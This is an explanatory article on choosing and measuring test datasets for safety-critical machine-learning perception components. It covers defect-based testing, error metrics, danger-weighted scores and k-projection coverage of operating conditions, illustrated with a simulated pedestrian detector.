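# Collecting adequate test datasets for safety-critical machine-learning components

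## What test data for a safety-critical component must show

A machine-learning (ML) component of a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Cars and trains use such components mainly for perception. For example, a neural network may find the pedestrians in a camera image or identify the track ahead. A component is safety-critical if its errors can injure or kill people, and engineers must evaluate it before anyone relies on it. They do so largely with a test dataset, a collection of inputs with known correct answers that the developers kept out of training.

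No one can photograph every situation a car may meet, so someone has to choose which images go into the test dataset. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, proposed a four-step process for this, based on the software engineering idea of naming the kinds of defect that matter and then collecting data likely to provoke them. The obvious alternative is to draw data at random, with or without some guidance. Comparing the two requires a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with a component that finds pedestrians in images from a car's front camera so that the car can brake before it hits them. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe such a detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built their system, SMIRK, in a simulator and published it with its test results.

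### Behaviour without a written specification

The braking logic in such a system is ordinary software. An engineer can specify that the car must react when the time to collision falls below four seconds, a tester can check the code against that requirement, and a programmer can fix the line that violates it. There is no comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels make up a person. Developers instead give a learning algorithm many images with a box around each pedestrian, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network (about 7.5 million in SMIRK) until the network's boxes match the ones provided.

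The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US consensus study, treats the data as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network responds sensibly to inputs that fall between the examples. Sometimes the network has learned something unintended, as with a system the study mentions that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Formal proof was little help because the methods did not scale to large networks, so engineers had to depend on testing.

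A requirement on a learned component has to be stated as a probability, for instance that the component detects stop signs correctly 91% of the time, as Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*. A tester may add a level of confidence, such as 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%.

Developers usually test a component by setting aside a random part of the collected images and reporting the share that it gets right. This held-out accuracy is weak evidence of safety because the test images come from the same collection as the training images and have the same gaps. If every bear in the collection stands in snow, the test will not show whether the component can recognize a bear anywhere else.

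An average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. On 139,526 test images, SMIRK's detector found 99.86% of the pedestrians. But it found only about 78% of those who were partly visible because they were entering or leaving the picture. These cases made up 778 images, roughly 0.6% of the set, but accounted for 169 of the 191 missed pedestrians. The same detector would have scored higher overall if the team had generated fewer of these images.

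### Datasets, operating conditions and the safety case

Developers normally divide their data by use. The learning algorithm fits the network to the training data. Developers then use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings. SMIRK's developers used them to set how confident the network must be before it reports a pedestrian. Developers use the test data last. Each time they adjust the component after seeing a test result, some knowledge of the test leaks into it, so Jöckel and colleagues want a new test dataset after every failed test and rebuild.

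Safety engineers often also separate two kinds of test data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes internal test data, which the developers use on candidate versions, from verification data, which people independent of the developers collect and manage. SMIRK followed an earlier version of this scheme. Its simulator offered eight human figures, and the team used different ones in each set. Children appeared only in the verification data, so the internal test data could not have shown how often the detector missed them. They accounted for 4,126 of its 4,255 misses on the verification data, nearly all of them more than 80 metres from the car and so beyond the range that the requirements covered.

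Two descriptions of a system's environment guide what goes into a test dataset. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which the system should work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: single-lane rural roads, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The operational profile states how often each kind of input will occur in use. *DeepSample* (2024) calls it "a probabilistic characterization of the expected usage". A car's ODD may include heavy rain at dusk even if, according to its profile, only one drive in 500 takes place in those conditions. The profile is harder to determine than the ODD. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the profile may not match the data developers already have and can change after the system goes into use.

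Test results serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test score alone proves little, so the safety case must also explain why the test data are sufficient for the conditions of that use.

Here, a failure is a wrong output on some input, such as one missed pedestrian in one image. A fault is the underlying cause, which may produce many failures. The term "fault" fits learned components less well than it fits code. Jöckel and colleagues argue that trained models have no equivalent of a fault, because nobody can locate and fix one individually. They seem right about repair, but the term is still useful when a group of failures shares a cause. For example, SMIRK's 169 misses at the edge of the picture look more like the result of one or two faults than of 169 separate ones.

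### The standard performance metrics

Suppose a tester cuts 1,000 small patches out of camera images. A pedestrian appears in 100 of them and the other 900 are empty. The detector reports a pedestrian in 90 of the 100 and, wrongly, in 45 of the 900. Engineers call the 90 correct reports true positives, the 10 missed pedestrians false negatives, the 45 false alarms false positives and the remaining 855 patches true negatives. From these counts follow:

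- **False negative rate**: missed pedestrians divided by all pedestrians, 10/100 = 10%.
- **Recall**: pedestrians found divided by all pedestrians, 90/100 = 90%. It is always one minus the false negative rate.
- **False positive rate**: false alarms divided by all empty patches, 45/900 = 5%.
- **Precision**: correct reports divided by all reports, 90/135 = 67%.

Accuracy, the share of all patches classified correctly, is 94.5%. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would still reach 90% on the same patches. Precision depends heavily on the share of patches that are empty. With 9,900 empty patches instead of 900 and the same two error rates, the same detector would raise 495 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 15%.

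The usual score for components that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For example, suppose a pedestrian covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and the component marks 20 pixels as pedestrian, 15 of them correctly. The overlap is 15 pixels and the union, which includes every pixel labelled pedestrian in the ground truth or the prediction, is 25, so the score for the pedestrian class is 15/25 = 0.60. For the background, the overlap is 75 and the union is 85, which gives 0.88. The mean over the two classes is 0.74.

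Box detectors use the same ratio to decide what counts as a hit. Borg and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted and the true box, and counted anything less as a false positive. The rule is somewhat harsh, since a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian may still be a good reason to brake. They also counted false positives per image instead of using the false positive rate, because an image contains no countable set of places where a pedestrian is absent.

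Which error matters more depends on the system around the component. The SMIRK team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do nothing about ghost braking, which can also be fatal. So the team allowed a false negative rate of at most 7% within 50 metres and at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

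Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. SMIRK has a runtime monitor, a check during use that rejects images unlike the training data. On the verification data, within 80 metres, the monitor cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The system still met both limits, but someone who looked only at the false positives would have misjudged the monitor's effect.

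### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

People test for two purposes. One is to find failures, so that developers can improve the component or restrict its use. The other is to estimate how often the component will fail in use, so that someone can decide whether to release it. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) uses the older software terms debug testing and operational testing, respectively.

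A dataset suited to estimating how often a component fails may be unsuited to studying its weaknesses, and vice versa. For example, a detector might miss 20% of half-hidden pedestrians and 0.1% of all others, in a city where 1% of pedestrians are half hidden. A representative dataset, one that follows the operational profile, would contain about 10 half-hidden people among 1,000 pedestrians. The detector would miss about two of them and perhaps one of the rest. That gives a fair estimate of the overall miss rate, 0.3%, but almost no information about the weakness. A targeted dataset of 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians would yield about 200 failures to study, but its miss rate of 20% would be nearly 70 times the rate for the city's pedestrians overall.

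Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, describe the same dilemma, in which testers get either tests that expose failures but do not represent real use, or representative tests that expose few failures. The problem gets worse as the component improves, because nearly every representative test then passes. They also warn that a representative sample gives a good estimate only while conditions stay the same, and that the estimate may be too optimistic if conditions drift.

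Experiments also show the conflict between exposing errors and estimating accuracy. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the selection method that exposed the most errors in classification tasks misjudged the model's accuracy by 73 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for random selection. The conflict does not always occur, though. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) calls the two aims "complementary but often conflicting", but in its experiments on models that classify program code, some statistical sampling strategies did not systematically worsen one to improve the other. Such strategies can select inputs suspected of causing errors more often than random selection would, then correct the accuracy estimate for this oversampling.

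This distinction also explains an apparent disagreement about what a test dataset should contain. Jöckel and colleagues expect a representative sample of the intended conditions, while Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. Both can be right, as long as nobody treats a failure rate measured on deliberately difficult data as a prediction of the failure rate on the road.

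Sahu and Carlan favor difficult data. They call a test dataset good if it uncovers possible defects, and adequate if it uncovers defects from every safety-critical class that the engineers have identified. On this view, a drop in measured performance after new data are added is a sign of success. A dataset can still be adequate in this sense if it misses a kind of defect that nobody thought of.

### Ways of choosing the data

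There are four broad approaches, and in practice developers mix them.

- **Random testing** draws inputs independently, either uniformly from the whole input space or according to the operational profile. For the pedestrian detector, the profile version could mean labelling random frames from ordinary driving.
- **Guided random testing** keeps the element of chance but steers it with feedback, for example towards images on which the network is uncertain or which differ from earlier tests.
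- **Partition testing** divides the input space into subdomains, such as near and far pedestrians by day and by night, and takes tests from each.
- **Defect-based testing** starts from classes of defect, such as missed pedestrians in fog, and looks for inputs likely to reveal them. A fitness function, for instance the false negative rate on the new images, then scores how well those inputs challenge the component.

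Sahu and Carlan recommend defect-based testing when random testing finds too few defects, and expect it to work best when the same defects recur.

Any of these would do if data cost nothing, but someone has to obtain each image and, outside a simulator, usually label it by hand. Guerriero and colleagues say test sets must stay small because of this cost. Even a few conditions produce many combinations. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations before anyone varies the road, the distance or the camera. Developers of a pedestrian detector who can afford to collect and label only a few thousand images therefore have to decide which ones to include.

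## A four-step process for collecting test data from classes of defect

Testers of ordinary software also have far more possible inputs than they can try, and many start with those that usually cause failures, such as a zero, an empty field or a number just past the permitted limit. Defect-based testing turns this habit into a method, which Sahu and Carlan adapted for collecting test data for ML components.

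### Defect-based testing in ordinary software

In *Defect-based testing* (2017), Alexander Pretschner defines a good test case as one that reveals potential defects cost-effectively. Earlier textbooks called a test good if it found a fault. Holling (2016), in *Defect-based Quality Assurance with Defect Models*, objects that by that definition a perfect program would have no good tests, although people would still want to test it before relying on it. Under Pretschner's definition, dividing by zero can be a good test even if the program handles it correctly.

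A defect class is a kind of deviation from what the program should do, such as division by zero. A defect model describes the class precisely enough for a person or a tool to look for tests that would expose it. Holling's tool 8Cage does this for programs in Simulink, a graphical language in which engineers draw software for cars, aircraft and medical devices as connected blocks. The tool searches the program for a block that divides whole numbers and has no guard against a zero divisor. Such a block may be harmless, because an earlier part of the program may prevent the divisor from being zero. So 8Cage treats the program's inputs as unknowns and tries to solve for values that make the divisor zero. If it finds some, it runs the program with them, and a crash or error message confirms the fault.

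Suppose f(i) is the divisor's value when the program receives input i. The defect model then reduces to the set of inputs for which f(i) = 0. This set separates the inputs that should trigger the failure from those that should not.

Few defects allow such a sharp division. An oven controller that overshoots the chosen temperature by thirty degrees is worse than one that overshoots by two. To find the worst case, a tester scores each test with a fitness function. Another of Holling's tools tries random scenarios on a controller, ranks them by how badly the controller does on requirements such as a limit on overshoot, and reports the worst.

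This preparation is worthwhile only if the selected inputs fail much more often than random ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a program fail, but one in ten does in a group selected by a defect model. Ten random tests have about a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, while ten tests from the group have a 65% chance. In a program without unguarded divisions, however, the division model finds nothing. Holling therefore calls a defect model effective only if it clearly beats random testing on a large share of the programs in a given field. A model can meet this standard only if its defect recurs across programs.

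In a field study, Holling found defects that recurred across projects, organisations and industries. Participating engineers estimated that about 20% of their tests already targeted known defects. But defects can also stop recurring. For example, Simulink has guarded divisions by default since a 2012 version, so there are fewer defects for the division model to find.

Systems built on machine learning can also fail in recurring ways. *EMBERS* (2026) describes a way of testing AI systems that answer questions by searching the web in many steps. Two of its authors read the same 100 failed runs, agreed on a set of categories, and then split the remaining runs between themselves. They found nine recurring kinds of defect. Because the list came entirely from past failures, it doesn't help predict new kinds.

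### The four steps

A neural network has no division block for a tool to search for. What remains of the method is a search for conditions under which the component tends to fail, whatever the cause inside the network. Sahu and Carlan look for these conditions mainly through gaps in the test data. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a data metric, or a method of producing data, and name the defect class that it addresses.
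2. Measure the dataset. If it misses the target value, collect new data.
3. Score the new data with a performance metric, which serves as the fitness function, and filter out data that do not challenge the component enough.
4. If necessary, choose another data metric and go through the steps again.

Before starting, a team needs an initial test dataset, metrics, and system-level safety requirements from which to derive the target values. For example, a pedestrian detector whose ODD includes fog might have an initial dataset of 1,000 images with one pedestrian in each, and miss 40 of the pedestrians, or 4%.

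For Step 1, the team might check which of the weather conditions in the ODD appear in the dataset. The matching defect class is pedestrians missed in weather that is in the ODD but has not been tested. The target for Step 2 could be that every weather condition appears. If the dataset contains no fog, the team could collect 100 images of pedestrians in fog from new drives, existing recordings, a test track or a simulator. Some gaps are not worth filling, so engineers should also consider how likely a situation is and how hard it would be to photograph. Sahu and Carlan mention that a metric might show a gap for a combination such as sunshine, snow and a rainbow.

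In Step 3, the team runs the detector on the fog images, and it misses 30 of the 100. The combined rate rises from 4% to 6.4% (70 in 1,100). The team is looking for this rise, although the detector itself is as good as before.

The combined figure means little on its own, since it depends on how many fog images the team collected. At the same miss rate in fog, ten fog images would have given 43 misses in 1,010, or 4.3%, and a thousand would have given 340 in 2,000, or 17%. Reporting 4% for the original conditions and 30% for fog is more informative. The 30% is still a rough estimate, because with only 100 fog images the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%.

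Step 4 is needed because every metric misses something. For example, Sahu and Carlan use k-projection coverage, the share of all possible combinations of k labelled conditions that the dataset contains. A single image is enough for a combination to count as covered, so they suggest also checking how many images each combination has. Other metrics they use concern sensitivity to noise and patterns of activity inside the network. They tried the process on a stop-sign recognizer and a component that finds railway track.

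Sahu and Carlan say that the target values should follow from the system's safety requirements, but give no procedure for deriving them. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres, for example, does not determine how many combinations of weather and lighting a test dataset should contain. Sahu and Carlan later concede that developers currently have to trust thresholds found by experimenting on a variety of datasets.

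Most possible inputs remain untested however often a team repeats the steps. Sahu and Carlan therefore add a runtime monitor to catch unfamiliar inputs. Some inputs will get past the monitor and make the component fail. The rate of these failures measures the remaining risk, and the team can add these inputs to the next version of the test dataset.

### Where the defect classes come from

Defect classes can be based on the component's false positives and false negatives. These classes identify the outcomes that matter but do not indicate which scenes to capture with the camera.

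Missed data targets are more specific. If the dataset should contain fog and does not, Sahu and Carlan count that as a defect class too. Strictly, the defect is in the dataset, and the detector may work well in fog. This approach relies on coverage, but Pretschner, Holling and colleagues (2013), in *A generic fault model for quality assurance*, proposed fault models as an alternative to coverage criteria because they saw no compelling evidence that coverage was better than random testing at finding faults. They were criticising coverage of a program's or model's structure, so the criticism does not carry over directly to coverage of weather and lighting. It is still a good reason not to skip Step 3, which checks whether filling a gap exposed any problems.

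A coverage metric also counts only the conditions that someone thought to label. Hazard analysis can extend the list. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. They divided the path from scene to result into seven parts: the light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described each part by a few parameters, such as the intensity of a light source. Then they combined every parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", and worked out what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

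| Part | Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Overexposed objects |
| Single object | Texture | No | No reliable match between two images |
| Groups of objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Confusion between objects in a regular pattern |
| Groups of objects | Reflectance | Close | A mirrored scene taken for a real one |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | Details lost in darkness |

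The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, some of which had several meanings and some none. After a year of work, with at least three people on each part, the list had 947 entries. The parameters for the medium include its transparency and the particles in it, so a team that works through the list should identify fog even if nobody had made "fog" a label.

Zendel and colleagues then compared the list with popular datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant and looked for at least one example of each. They found 34 in the Middlebury dataset of 2006, 57 in the Middlebury dataset of 2014 and 76 (26%) in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. KITTI covered only 19 more hazards than the 2014 Middlebury dataset, although it had more than eight times as many image pairs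 (194 against 23). All three datasets lacked many effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor.

A list of hazards is useful only if the hazards cause errors. To check this, the experts outlined the affected areas in the images, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the same images. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was higher than over the whole image, at 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference.

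The results for KITTI were erratic because the correct distances came from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials confuse laser scanners as well as cameras. KITTI had correct values for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined areas. Anyone collecting difficult data may therefore find that the hardest parts of an image can't be scored. The six algorithms were hand-designed rather than learned, so a neural network might struggle with different entries on the list.

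### Weighting errors by the danger they cause

The false negative rate, used as the fitness function in Step 3, counts a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement as much as one directly in front of the car. The fog images would raise the combined rate to 6.4% whether the 30 missed people stood 15 metres away or 60. Several research groups have proposed metrics that give more weight to dangerous errors.

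One approach is to work out how hard the car would have to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking that it would have required at any moment while the detector was missing it. For a pedestrian standing in the car's path, their equations reduce to

a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

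where a is the deceleration, v the car's speed, R the distance to the pedestrian and t the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian 60 metres away requires gentle braking of 1.7 m/s². At 15 metres the figure is 8.9 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that they take as the limit of emergency braking.

Kaul and colleagues score false alarms by the speed the car would lose in braking unnecessarily. In one recording, a false detection lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. They recommend using the scores to pick out failures that deserve study, but warn that the scores cannot replace tests in which the car's software reacts to what it perceives.

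*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how badly a collision would injure someone. It builds on a metric from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2020 and already accounted for speed, distance, size and potential damage. EPSM weights a missed object by its criticality multiplied by its severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

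Criticality expresses how urgently the car needs to know about the object. For another vehicle on a collision course, it depends on the time to collision, T, in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5))).

This gives 0.82 at two seconds and 0.18 at three. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so their criticality is 1 whenever they are within about four seconds' walk of the car, or five to six metres. Severity comes from accident statistics. For a 40-year-old pedestrian, the formulas give a severity of about 0.64 if the car travels at 50 km/h and 0.27 at 30 km/h.

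A scene's score gives the worst miss sixteen times the normal weight and the second worst four times, so many easy detections cannot make up for one dangerous miss. In one example, the detector failed to detect a car approaching from the left until the two vehicles collided. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

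Across 4,995 frames from 159 crash scenarios, Gamerdinger and colleagues report a mean F1 of 0.974 for object detection and a mean safety score of 0.697 for objects alone. The final safety score, which also covers lane detection, averaged 0.552. The two kinds of score agreed in most scenarios, but the experiment shows that they can diverge. The experiment provides little evidence about how safe real detectors are, because the detections came from a statistical model of a sensor and every scenario involved a collision.

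A weighted score could change which data a team keeps. SMIRK's images of distant children make excellent test data when judged by the false negative rate, but they would rank near the bottom on a score based on braking. However, the team would have to record speeds and distances with each image, which an ordinary collection of labelled photographs does not include.

### Problems with "good" and "adequate"

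Sahu and Carlan's definition of a good dataset refers to possible defects, but Step 3 tests for a drop in measured performance, which only actual defects can cause. Suppose the detector had missed 4 of the 100 fog images instead of 30. The miss rate would have stayed at 4%, and a strict filter would have removed the images. The dataset would again have contained no fog, and the team would have lost its evidence that the detector can cope with fog.

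Holling's point about perfect programs also applies to the definition of "adequate". If a component has no defects in one of the identified classes, no dataset can uncover one, so no dataset can be adequate. A more workable definition would require data that would expose such a defect if the component had one. A team could then use Step 3 to decide where to collect more images, while keeping the images that the component handles correctly.

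Filtering by failures also makes the dataset specific to the current model. Suppose the team has 100 fog images, keeps only the 30 in which the detector missed the pedestrian, and then trains a new version. The new version might find 27 of those 30 pedestrians but miss 20 of the 70 that the old one found. The filtered dataset would show a miss rate of 10% in fog, but the rate on all 100 images would be 23%. *GIST* (2023) notes that developers who generate test inputs for a particular network have to repeat the work for every new one, and proposes reusing test sets from existing networks instead.

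The problem is worse if the developers train the new version on the failed images themselves. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) points out that the network may then pass the old tests because it has memorised them, which gives developers a "false sense of robustness". It suggests retesting with other inputs that the old model got wrong and that were not used in the retraining.

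Another difficulty is that the formal definition of "adequate" covers only the defect classes that engineers have identified. Elsewhere, Sahu and Carlan describe an adequate dataset as able to detect all possible types of defect, but nobody could show that a dataset does this. The formal definition can be checked, but it favours teams with short lists, because engineers who have thought only of fog need only fog images. A reviewer should therefore examine how the engineers arrived at their list before asking whether the data cover it. A reviewer can examine a systematic analysis like that of Zendel and colleagues, though they do not regard their own list as final. It has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to the dissertation *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

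The choice of metrics is just as open, because Sahu and Carlan leave it outside the scope of their work. They acknowledge that the process is only as good as the metrics, and observe that in practice developers use the metrics they have tools for or experience with. Two competent teams could therefore follow all four steps for the same detector and collect quite different datasets, each adequate by that team's metrics. Sahu and Carlan want safety engineers to justify the choice in the safety case, and plan to develop a way to select metrics that make up for each other's known limitations.

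Sahu and Carlan respond to the worry about missing classes by continuing data collection throughout the system's life. Developers add data whenever they identify new operating conditions, including after release. This is a sensible way to improve a component, but it is less help in deciding whether to release the first version. If nobody thinks of fog, and the monitor does not flag it as unfamiliar, the first fog images will come from cars already on the road. Sahu and Carlan describe designing monitors for uncovered situations as a challenge. They also present their process as a complement to random testing. Fog is an example of why a team might want both, since random frames from ordinary driving would eventually include it even if nobody had thought of it, but perhaps in only a few images.

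## Measuring how many operating conditions a dataset covers

A team can check its dataset for fog by going down a list of weather conditions, but combinations of conditions are harder to check. A detector may work in daytime rain and on dry nights but fail in rain at night, so a dataset with many rainy images and many night images can still have a dangerous gap. To measure such gaps, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proposed k-projection coverage in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). Sahu and Carlan use this measure.

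### Covering pairs instead of every combination

If experts describe a car's operational design domain (ODD) by 20 conditions, such as weather, road surface and time of day, with three possible values each, there are 3^20, or 3,486,784,401, combinations. Someone who labelled one image per second without a break would need about 110 years to label one image of each combination.

The number becomes manageable if the team asks only that every two values from different conditions appear together in some image. There are 190 ways to choose two conditions out of 20 and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 1,710 pairs. For triples, the count is 1,140 times 27, or 30,780. (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka print 10,260, apparently because they multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

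The team needs far fewer images than that, because every image has a value for all 20 conditions and so covers 190 pairs at once. Borg and colleagues chose test scenarios for SMIRK this way. Their six parameters, including the pedestrian's position, appearance and speed, allow 2,430 combinations, and they report that 25 scenarios cover all pairs. But six appearances and five crossing angles alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them, so either they ruled some pairs out or the count is wrong.

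Software testers call this approach combinatorial testing. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that it assumes most failures require only a few conditions to occur together.

### Weights and constraints

To calculate k-projection coverage, a team first labels every image with one value for each condition. For any choice of k conditions, each combination of their values is a cell, and the image falls into one of those cells. Engineers also give every value a weight, a whole number that expresses its importance. A cell requires as many images as the product of its weights. If fog and night have a weight of 3 and all other values a weight of 1, "fog at night" requires nine images and "fog by day" three. Constraints remove cells that cannot occur. The coverage is then

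coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c),

where both sums run over all possible cells c for every choice of k conditions, n(c) is the number of images in the cell and w(c) is the number it requires. Images beyond the required number don't count, so a team cannot raise its score by collecting more of the same.

One of the paper's examples has three conditions with three values each, and all weights are 2. In its dataset of six images, three share one set of labels, two share a second set, and the last has a third. No value occurs in more than one set. For single conditions (k = 1), each condition requires six images, two per value. The dataset supplies five of them, because one of the three images with the same labels is surplus, so coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For pairs of conditions (k = 2), each combination of two values requires four images, and coverage is only 18/108, or 17%.

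If all weights are 1, the metric equals the combinatorial coverage defined in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). That paper also uses a version that measures the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. For example, if the test data contain 40 pairs and 10 of them never occur in the training data, the figure is 25%. A team could use this version to check whether a held-out test dataset merely repeats the conditions the component was trained on.

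### Six photographs of a motorway

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, built the metric into an open-source toolbox for neural networks in cars. They illustrated it with six photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich, labelled by five conditions:

- weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny)
- time (day or night)
- the car's lane (inner or outer)
- the road's shape (straight, bending left or bending right)
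- surface (dry or wet)

These allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Each of the six photographs shows a different combination, so they cover 6/72, or 8.3%.

To count the possible pairs of values, multiply the number of values for each two conditions and add the products. Weather forms 27 pairs with the other four conditions, time forms 14 with the remaining three, lane forms 10 with the last two, and shape and surface form 6 with each other, which makes 57. The photographs cover 32 of these, or 56%. Each of the six photographs contains ten pairs, so 28 of the 60 are repeats.

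The toolbox then suggests photographing a right-hand bend from the inner lane, on a cloudy night with a dry road. This photograph would add seven new pairs and raise coverage to 39/57, or 68%. Full coverage requires at least nine photographs, because weather and road shape alone form nine pairs.

Users can also rule out impossible scenes, such as sunshine at night. In this example, that constraint would leave 60 combinations and 56 pairs.

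### Choosing the next image

The search for the next image is an integer program, a type of optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. Every value of every condition has a variable x, which is 1 if the new image should have that value. An image has only one kind of weather, so the three weather variables must add up to 1, and likewise for the other conditions. Every cell that still needs images has a variable y, which is 1 if the new image would fall into it. For a pair of values, this constraint links the variables:

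0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 2y ≤ 1.

If the image has both values, x₁ + x₂ is 2 and y must be 1. Otherwise, y must be 0. The solver looks for the image with the largest sum of y, the number of unfilled cells it would help fill. The team then obtains such an image, updates the counts, and repeats these steps until no cell needs more images.

Picking the best next image each time may lead to a larger dataset than necessary. The program also treats all unfilled cells alike, even though the weights mark some as more important. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka mention both points as future work.

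They also proved how hard these calculations are. The number of images needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of conditions, but for pairs or triples it grows only polynomially. Going from 20 conditions to 40 raises the number of pairs about fourfold, to 7,020, but squares the number of full combinations. A computer can calculate the coverage of pairs or triples quickly unless there are constraints, in which case it may take much longer because it has to check for each cell whether any permitted scene could fill it. Finding the fewest additional images is easy if each single value only has to appear in at least one image. For triples, even deciding whether one new image could raise the coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. These are worst-case results, and a commercial solver handled their small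 example.

The component in that example detects the car in front. The team defined six conditions: the weather, whether the road curves, the number of lanes, which lane the car is in, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. Their values form 70 pairs, one of which is impossible because a car can't be in the second lane of a single-lane road. The team started with five images, and the program proposed six more scenes, one after another. A plugin set up each scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, and took a picture from the simulated car. With these six synthetic images, the dataset covered all 69 possible pairs. The demonstration shows that the method can find and fill gaps automatically. It doesn't show that filling them helps to find failures, because the team reported how coverage rose but not how the detector performed on the new images.

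A team may also have reasons to fill one gap before another, even if filling the other would cover more cells. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares existing datasets with the ODDs of a heavy truck and a tram in city traffic, and recommends first collecting scenes that matter to both vehicles.

### Labelling the conditions automatically

All of this requires each image to be labelled for every condition, an assumption that *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) states explicitly. With 20 conditions, a dataset of 10,000 images needs 200,000 labels. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, might provide these labels.

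Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this with 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts such as road markings, signs and types of weather. When they gave GPT-4o a plain list of all the concepts, it found the right one for 40% of the images. This rose to 73% when they split the task among five prompts, each written for a specialist in one subject and including instructions on how to reason. With such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo, a smaller model, 45%. For weather, the three better models scored between 69% and 77%. Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a car to rely on while driving, but good enough for offline work where people can correct mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

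For measuring coverage, however, false labels are worse than missed ones, because a false label can hide a real gap, while a missed label only leads the team to waste some effort filling a gap that doesn't exist. For example, if a dataset of 10,000 images contains no fog but a model wrongly reports fog in 0.5% of them, the dataset will appear to have 50 images of fog. The test with 232 concepts could not measure false labels, because each image had only one correct answer on record. In a second test, on street scenes with simpler concepts, 82% of GPT-4o's detections and 71% of Gemini's were correct. It would be sensible for a person to check the images in every sparsely filled cell, since these cells contain few images by definition.

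Wrong labels also distort the error rate a team measures for a condition, since some images labeled "fog" show clear weather. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) examines this effect with labels of good, medium and bad quality, and estimates a corrected error rate for each group of images.

### What full coverage can hide

With weights of 1, a single image fills a cell. If a detector misses half of all pedestrians in the rain at night, there is an even chance that a single image will not show the problem. It helps to set higher weights, so that each cell needs more images, and to count how many images each cell has. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a test generator for simulated road junctions that counts how often it has produced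 each situation and, once it has covered them all, aims for roughly equal numbers.

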